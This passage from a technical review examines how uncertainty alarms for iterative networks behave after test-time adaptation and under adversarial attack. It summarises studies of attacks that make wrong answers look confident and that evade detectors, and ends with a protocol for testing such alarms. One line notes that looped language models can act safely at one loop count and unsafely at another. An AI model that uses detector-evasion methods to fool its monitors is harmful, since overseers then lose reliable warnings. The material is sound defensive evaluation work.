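and it needs no correct answer. Durasov and colleagues explain that without the frozen copy, training could pull the second answer towards a wrong first one, or teach the network to copy whatever answer it receives. The copy prevents both. It can't help when it repeats the wrong answer itself, because the loss is then already zero.

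They tested the method on inputs unlike the training data. The table gives the results for single inputs or small batches, and for an online version that keeps its adapted weights from one batch to the next:

| Task | Measure | No adaptation | Smallest batch | Largest batch | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road maps | Quality of the overlap (higher is better) | 39.5 | 46.4 | 48.7 | 69.8 |
| Lift-to-drag ratio of wings | Average error | 38.2 | 37.6 | 37.4 | 34.1 |
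| Drag of cars | Average error | 0.501 | 0.446 | 0.412 | 0.385 |

The gain is large for roads, moderate for cars and small for wings. Even after the best adaptation, predictions for unfamiliar wings are off by 34 on average, while the ratios of the training wings ranged from 0 to 60. Those predictions are close to useless, so an alarm on such a wing should stay on.

The online results probably overstate how well the method would work in real use. Durasov and colleagues presented the inputs in order of increasing difficulty. They ranked roads by the network's true errors and shapes by their true aerodynamic performance. This order let the network adapt gradually, but inputs in real use may change abruptly or go back and forth.

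On ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and other damage, the method was more accurate than four other ways of adapting a network at every level of damage. It takes four to six times as long as an ordinary prediction, which is one reason to reserve it for flagged inputs. Durasov and colleagues note that a single input sometimes contains too little information for the network to adapt. Larger batches generally worked better.

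#### The score after adaptation

After adaptation, the distance between the two answers no longer works as a warning, because adaptation shrinks it whether or not the answers become more accurate. In Durasov and colleagues' measurements on wings, the distances for unfamiliar shapes fell towards those for familiar ones, while the prediction errors remained large.

The same problem is better documented for TENT, a method that adapts a classifier by making its predictions more confident. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) found that TENT tripled the calibration error on noisy photographs, and *MIRA* (2026) notes that such training can strengthen a wrong prediction. The size of the effect may differ because TENT reduces entropy rather than the distance between two answers, but in both cases training lowers the quantity that would otherwise serve as the alarm.

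Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, tried to keep an alarm working while the network changes. Adaptation altered the scale of the uncertainties, so instead of keeping a fixed threshold they chose a new one after every update, using 1,000 labelled examples from the original data. Their monitor estimates whether the error rate of the whole stream has risen too far. It raised an alarm within 25 batches on heavily damaged photographs. It also raised an alarm when they deliberately made TENT collapse, so that the network gave every image the same label. For methods that adapt only the last layer, uncertainty was a poor signal, and the distance from an image's internal features to the nearest class worked better.

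With Idempotent Test-Time Training, the simplest approach is to keep any alarm the original network raised. An independent checker, such as a separately trained network or a person, can then assess whether the adapted answer should replace the original.

Using the distance after adaptation requires putting every calibration input through the same adaptation before setting a threshold. If the network adapts to one input at a time and restores its weights after each, the procedure is fixed and the conformal guarantee still holds for exchangeable inputs. However, the alarm may detect very little, since adaptation leaves familiar and unfamiliar inputs with similar distances. The online version also loses the guarantee, because the network's weights have changed since it scored the calibration set.

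## Testing the score against adversarial inputs

A calibrated threshold does not guarantee that the alarm will catch manipulated inputs. If the attacker ignores the score, the network might converge differently on these inputs than on ordinary ones. That difference might disappear under an adaptive attack, which takes both the network and the score into account. Iteration might also make a network harder to fool, which would be useful even if the score detected no manipulated inputs.

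Durasov and colleagues (2024) did not test the variance score on adversarial inputs, and no later study appears to have attacked it. The evidence comes from related networks, mostly classifiers of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. These studies usually let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on its scale of 0 to 255, a budget written as 8/255. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps in the direction that most increases the network's error and keeps the total change within the budget.

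### Convergence on manipulated images

Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models with Explicit Regulations*, compared how well a deep equilibrium model settles on clean and attacked photographs. They measured the relative size of one further change,

$$\frac{\|f(z_N, x) - z_N\|}{\|f(z_N, x)\|}$$

where $z_N$ is the state after the last of eight solver steps. Its distribution was similar for clean and attacked photographs, although the attacks made no effort to control it. A score based on the last change would have separated them poorly.

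The entropy of the final prediction did differ between clean and attacked images. Yang and colleagues attacked every validation image in 144 ways, and on average more than three quarters of the clean images had lower entropy than their attacked versions. An alarm can't make that comparison because it receives only one version of each image. The mean difference was also small, at most about 0.21 nats, while the maximum entropy for ten classes is 2.3 nats. The AUROC across different images would probably be below 0.75.

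In one example plotted step by step, entropy fell steadily for the clean image but stayed high for the attacked one, which the model got wrong. If this is typical, a variance score could rate clean images as less reliable than attacked ones, because probabilities change more across steps when they sharpen than when they stay flat. The entropy of the averaged outputs, described earlier for camouflaged objects, would correctly rate the attacked image as less reliable.

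*A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models* (Yang, Pang and Liu, 2022) reports slow convergence in networks that were trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. This earlier finding is not evidence that attacks themselves slow convergence. One of the models never came near a fixed point in eight solver steps, and its relative change stayed above 0.75 throughout. Models trained this way needed the solver set to 18 steps to reach a fixed point.

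That slowness is a property of the trained model, so it does not indicate that a particular image was manipulated. Clean calibration images would also converge slowly, so the threshold would already account for it. Adversarial training does not always slow convergence. One adversarially trained model, which used a different approximation of the gradient, reached a relative change of 0.04 within the small step limit.

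Attacked images did take longer in Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*. Their network first classifies an image, then runs in reverse to generate the image features that its answer would imply. Each pass moves the working features $h$ part of the way towards the generated ones $g$:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \eta\,(g_{t+1} - h_t)$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 0.1, a feature with value 5 moves to 4.8 if its generated value is 3. The features and the label should eventually agree. On small pictures of clothing, a network trained with five passes corrected wrong predictions on attacked images over successive passes. It took more passes to reach a consistent answer on more heavily altered images.

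However, these attacks targeted only the answer after the first pass, so later passes could undo the manipulation. Huang and colleagues also did not test the number of passes as a detection score.

Long, Lin and Yang (2024), in *Adversarial Detection with a Dynamically Stable System*, came closer to testing a convergence score, by building a loop around an ordinary classifier:

1. Find the 3% of pixels that seem to contribute most to the current label.
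2. Blank them out and let a second network fill them in from the rest of the image.
3. Repeat with the repaired image.
4. After each round, record how far the image and the classifier's output have moved from the originals.
5. Combine these distances into one score with logistic regression.

Normal images, even with random noise added, tend to stay close to where they started, while attacked images drift away. Averaged over six attacks, the AUROC for detecting attacked images was 0.998 for handwritten digits, 0.978 for CIFAR-10 and 0.945 for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The results varied by attack. With one CIFAR-100 classifier, the AUROC was 0.999 for projected gradient descent but 0.863 for DeepFool, which pushes an image toward the nearest decision boundary.

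The logistic regression had been trained on examples of the same attack it was tested on. When Long and colleagues trained it on one simple attack and tested it on five others, its average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.911 when it used only the classifier's outputs and 0.737 when it used only pixel distances. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector.

### Misleading gradients

An attack that follows a wrong gradient can fail even against a weak network, and its failure then looks like robustness. Deep equilibrium models are prone to this because software usually computes their gradients from the fixed point and ignores the steps that led there. With a single number as the state, the formula is

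$$\frac{dz^*}{dx} = \frac{\partial f/\partial x}{1 - \partial f/\partial z}$$

The gradient formula from implicit differentiation is correct only if the solver has reached the fixed point. For example, if $f(z,x) = 1.5z + x$, the fixed point is $-2x$, so the formula gives a slope of −2. But repeated passes move away from this fixed point. Starting from zero, three passes give $x$, $2.5x$ and $4.75x$, so the actual slope after three passes is 4.75. An attacker who used the formula to try to raise the output would decrease $x$ and lower the output instead.

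Yang, Pang and Liu saw the same kind of failure in their model that never reached a fixed point:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.2% |
| Fixed-point gradient, 10 steps | 80.0% |
| Fixed-point gradient, 1,000 steps | 80.1% |
| Gradient through a few extra passes, 10 steps | 37.1% |
| Gradient through a few extra passes, 1,000 steps | 36.4% |
| Queries only, no gradient | 6.0% |

Accuracy rose slightly under the attack that used the fixed-point gradient, a clear sign that the gradient was wrong. The attack that used no gradient did by far the most damage, although it had the least information about the model.

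The problem remains even when the model reaches its fixed point, if the system uses earlier states. With early stopping as a defence, a model with up to 50 solver steps had an accuracy of 87.0% on clean images and 73.9% under a standard attack on the final state. Accuracy fell to 12.4% when Yang and colleagues estimated gradients for the intermediate states and attacked those. A variance score depends on every output, so a fair attack on it needs gradients through every pass.

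The network with generative feedback shows a subtler symptom. After adversarial training with two passes, its accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images was:

| Attack | Aimed at the first pass | Aimed at the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 48.9% | 49.4% |
| Gradient estimated from queries | 68.8% | 51.5% |

Targeting the final answer made the query-based attack much more effective but did not help the gradient-based one, though it should help any attacker because the network returns that answer. Huang and colleagues explain that some operations in the loop have no usable derivative, so the attack approximates it, and that unrolling the passes makes the network much deeper. A better gradient might well lower the accuracy further. Accuracy under any set of attacks is only an upper limit on a network's true robustness.

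### Robustness from iteration itself

A small change to a deep equilibrium model's input moves its fixed point, and the model then converges to the wrong place. The fixed point attracts nearby states, so the model can correct small changes to its state, but this doesn't protect it against changes to the input. Without adversarial training, Yang, Pang and Liu's model classified 92.5% of clean images correctly and none of the attacked ones.

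With adversarial training, iterative and ordinary networks are close:

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Lowest accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.5% | 48.5% |
| Deep equilibrium model of similar size | 79.7% | 47.1% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 86.1% | 52.2% |
| Deep equilibrium model of similar size | 81.2% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES training | 81.5% | 49.1% |
| Later deep equilibrium model, TRADES training | 78.9% | 51.5% |
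| Ordinary network in the feedback study | 79.1% | 42.3% |
| Network with generative feedback | 78.7% | 48.9% |

TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the predictions for clean and attacked versions of an image. The later deep equilibrium model uses TRADES but applies the loss to a randomly chosen solver step, much like the random number of passes in Durasov and colleagues' toy problem. At prediction time, it also repeatedly adjusts the input slightly to make the prediction more certain. These adjustments lower the entropy, which might otherwise have revealed an attacked image, so a system that uses them should record the entropy first.

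The tests of this later model were also more convincing. In a separate comparison, gradient attacks reduced its accuracy to 53–57%, while a query-based attack on 1,000 images reduced it to about 67%. This is the expected pattern when the gradients are informative.

Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024), in *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained with Equilibrium Propagation?*, tested networks in which neighbouring layers influence each other in both directions until the network reaches a steady state. On CIFAR-10, the networks' accuracy averaged 0.58 over four attacks at all the strengths tested, compared with 0.43 for an ordinary convolutional network and 0.60 to 0.61 for adversarially trained ones. The steady-state networks achieved this without adversarial training and without losing accuracy on clean images.

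Averaging over attack strengths can hide poor results against strong attacks because the average includes weak ones. The adversarially trained networks did better under projected gradient descent and under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. The settling network also learned by a different rule from the ordinary one, so settling alone may not explain its advantage. The attacks became stronger as they covered more settling steps, up to about 70, so testing with fewer steps would have overstated the network's robustness.

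### Attacks on the uncertainty estimate

Uncertainty scores have a poor record against attackers who want a wrong answer to pass as reliable. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) describe a typical case in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*. A 2017 detector used the variance of Monte Carlo dropout predictions and caught 96% of attacked CIFAR-10 images with a 1% false alarm rate. Later that year, an adaptive attack evaded it 98% of the time, though it needed noticeably larger changes to the images.

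Detectors can look good against ordinary attacks because of how uncertainty changes as an attack pushes an image towards a wrong class. Uncertainty first rises because the image approaches the boundary between two classes, then falls once the image is well inside the wrong class. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves the image near the boundary, where an uncertainty score is likely to flag it. An attack that continues further can produce a wrong answer with low uncertainty.

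Ledda and colleagues studied attackers who manipulate a model's uncertainty estimate, whether or not its answer is correct. An overconfidence attack lowers the estimate, so that a doctor might accept a doubtful tumour outline without checking. An underconfidence attack raises it, so that false alarms overwhelm reviewers. Their experiments cover overconfidence attacks.

On CIFAR-10, such attacks reduced the variance of a five-member ensemble to about $10^{-6}$ at the full budget, while one with dropout throughout training stayed near $10^{-4}$. The ensemble was the easiest of these methods to manipulate, even though it is the standard benchmark for uncertainty on ordinary data. The attacks did not reduce accuracy, so monitoring accuracy would not have revealed them.

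They also altered unfamiliar images in a mixture of 600 CIFAR-10 and 900 CIFAR-100 photographs. With large enough changes, the familiar images became the most uncertain, so a system that rejected uncertain inputs would have discarded them and kept the unfamiliar ones. A single-pass method that measures the distance to the nearest class centre was even easier to attack, because moving an image towards a wrong class centre both changes the predicted label and lowers the uncertainty.

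The variance of successive outputs has no obvious protection against such attacks. An attacker with access to the network can compute how each pixel affects this variance, just as with the variance of an ensemble. Making the passes agree may be easier than making five separate networks agree, because all passes share the same weights, though nobody appears to have tested this. An attacker may not have to target the score at all if the altered input leads to a false fixed point, where a wrong answer is stable.

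#### What adversarial training changes

In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) examined 23 adversarially trained classifiers. They measured how much an attacker could change the uncertainty for each image by computing the uncertainty span, which is the highest entropy the attacker could produce minus the lowest.

Their theory explains why adversarial training should help. Suppose there are two classes, the true probability of class A is $z$, and an attacker can lower the predicted probability of the correct class by $\beta$. If the network predicts $\alpha$ for class A, its expected loss under attack is

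$$-z\log(\alpha - \beta) - (1-z)\log(1 - \alpha - \beta)$$

and the best prediction is $\alpha = z - \beta(2z-1)$. With $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the network should predict 0.74, which raises the entropy from 0.33 to 0.57 nats. Adversarial training thus makes a network underconfident, so an attacker has to lower the entropy further to make it look certain. Preventing label changes also limits how high the entropy can go, because it peaks at the boundary between the classes. The derivation treats $\beta$ as fixed and assumes unlimited data, so it is a guide to what happens in real networks and not a guarantee.

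The average span ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 nats, out of a possible 2.30, for the CIFAR-10 classifiers with reliable results, and from 1.35 to 2.27, out of a possible 6.91, for the ImageNet classifiers. Resistance to label changes only roughly predicted the span. On CIFAR-10, the classifier with the widest span was 63.9% accurate under ordinary attacks, while the one with the narrowest reliable span was 52.5% accurate. The classifier with the narrowest reliable span was also very underconfident, with accuracy on clean images 0.39 above its average confidence.

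One classifier had a much narrower span, 0.15, but Ledda and colleagues marked the result as unreliable. This classifier solves a differential equation to reach its answer, and networks of this kind are known for misleading gradients. Its span may be narrow only because it was the hardest classifier to attack properly.

Adversarial training also preserved some ability to detect unfamiliar images. Ledda and colleagues mixed 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with 800 from classes absent from the training data, and attacked only those 800. The attack lowered AUROC from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68 for five of the six classifiers tested. For the sixth, AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.35, which means that entropy was usually lower for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. They measured only entropy, under gradient attacks, so the results may not carry over to the variance of successive outputs.

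### Why robust detection is hard

Detecting every attack is nearly as hard as classifying attacked images correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector that works against all changes up to size $\epsilon$ implies a classifier that works against all changes up to $\epsilon/2$. The classifier handles an image as follows:

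1. If the detector accepts the image, return its predicted label.
2. If the detector rejects it, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.

Suppose an attacker has moved a clean image by at most $\epsilon/2$. The search must succeed, because the clean image lies within range and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most $\epsilon/2$ from the attacked image, and so at most $\epsilon$ from the clean one. The detector rejects every wrongly labelled image within that distance, so an accepted image must have the correct label.

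This gives a check on published results. If a detector and its classifier handled 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly against every change up to 16/255, they would imply a classifier with 90% accuracy under attacks of up to 8/255. The most robust of Ledda and colleagues' 23 CIFAR-10 classifiers reached 71%. Long and colleagues report excellent detection of projected gradient descent even at 16/255. If their detector also held against every adaptive attack, it would imply a huge advance in classification, so it is more likely that an adaptive attack would succeed. Tramèr applied this check to 13 published detectors and found that the claims for 11 of them implied classifiers far beyond the state of the art.

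The argument does not rule out useful detectors. The search in step 2 is impossible in practice, since each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image could be set to up to 17 levels within a distance of 8/255. A fast detector might therefore exist even if no equally robust fast classifier does. The argument also concerns an attacker who can find any weakness within the budget, so a detector may still stop attackers who do not know about it or can make only a few queries.

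### Detectors for single images and for batches

Some recent detectors examine a batch of inputs together. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a set of clean reference images with a window of recent queries and tests whether both come from the same distribution. An earlier standard method, which compares the average features of the two sets, needs large windows. In the USAD paper's measurements, this earlier method detected 91% of windows with 100 attacked images but only 59% of windows with 20.

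USAD adds two comparisons. One is how widely the features are spread, which it measures as

$$V = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a)] - \mathbb{E}[k(a,b)]$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the features of two random images from the same set and $k$ is a measure of similarity. If every image has a similarity of 1 to itself and different images average 0.7, the spread is 0.3. If the average for recent queries is 0.5, their spread is 0.5, and the difference of 0.2 counts as evidence of an attack. The other comparison adds random noise to each image and measures how its features respond, since attacked images often lie close to a decision boundary.

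To set the threshold, USAD pools both sets, reshuffles them many times and recomputes the combined statistic each time. For a 5% false-alarm rate, it flags a window whose original statistic exceeds 95% of the reshuffled ones. With only ten queries, all attacked with a budget of 4/255, it detected nearly every window. The other methods' detection rates were at least 24.8 percentage points lower.

| Detector | Judges | Reported detection on CIFAR-10 | Attack aware of the detector |
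|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout variance, 2017 | single images | 96% at 1% false alarms | evaded it with 98% success |
| Long and colleagues | single images | AUROC of 0.978 | not reported |
| Zhou and colleagues | batches | close to 100% of windows of ten | reported to withstand one |

These figures are not directly comparable, because detecting a change in a batch is easier than identifying the attacked images within it. After a batch alarm, someone has to inspect the whole batch. At a 5% false-alarm rate, 10,000 clean images in batches of ten would produce about 50 false alarms and 500 images to review. Harmless changes, such as a run of winter photographs, may also set off the alarm. An attacker who needs only one success could hide a single altered image among many ordinary ones.

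A convergence score that is weak on single images might still detect attacks on batches. Suppose the score separates attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.6, and the scores of each group follow bell curves of equal width. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it would flag about 10% of single attacked images. Averaging the score over 100 images makes it vary much less, so at the same false-alarm rate the average would flag about 97% of batches in which every image was attacked. If only 20 of the 100 images were attacked, it would flag about 18% of batches.

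### A test protocol

A test of the variance score should start from a network with a fixed number of passes and a threshold chosen on clean images. Road maps and aerodynamic predictions have no labels to flip, so the tester must also define a harmful error, such as a missing road or a pressure error above a set limit. The test then has four parts:

1. **Attacks unaware of the score.** Attack the final answer alone, and record every output. Include attacks that continue after the first harmful error, because stopping there tends to leave uncertainty high.
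2. **Attacks aware of the score.** Look for inputs that cause a harmful error and also score below the threshold. Test separately whether an attacker can lower the score on unfamiliar inputs or raise it on good answers. Use gradients through all passes, which is affordable with three, and compare the results with an attack that uses only queries. If the query attack does more damage, or more steps make the gradient attack weaker, the gradients are probably misleading.
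3. **Transfer across numbers of passes.** Create attacks against one, three and six passes, for example, and test each set at all three settings, with a separate threshold for each. Looped language models can behave safely at one loop count and unsafely at another, so a result at one setting should not stand in for the rest.
4. **Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate.** Report the share of harmful errors that the alarm catches at false-alarm rates such as 1% and 5%, along with the share of all inputs on which the attacker causes an undetected error. Report the same figures for prediction entropy, where it exists, and for an ensemble with similar prediction time.

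The share of undetected errors matters because detection rates alone can mislead. Suppose an unaware attack causes errors on 800 of 1,000 images and the alarm detects 720 of them. The detection rate is 90%, and 80 errors go undetected. An aware attack might cause errors on only 500 images, but if the alarm detects 50 of those, 450 go undetected.
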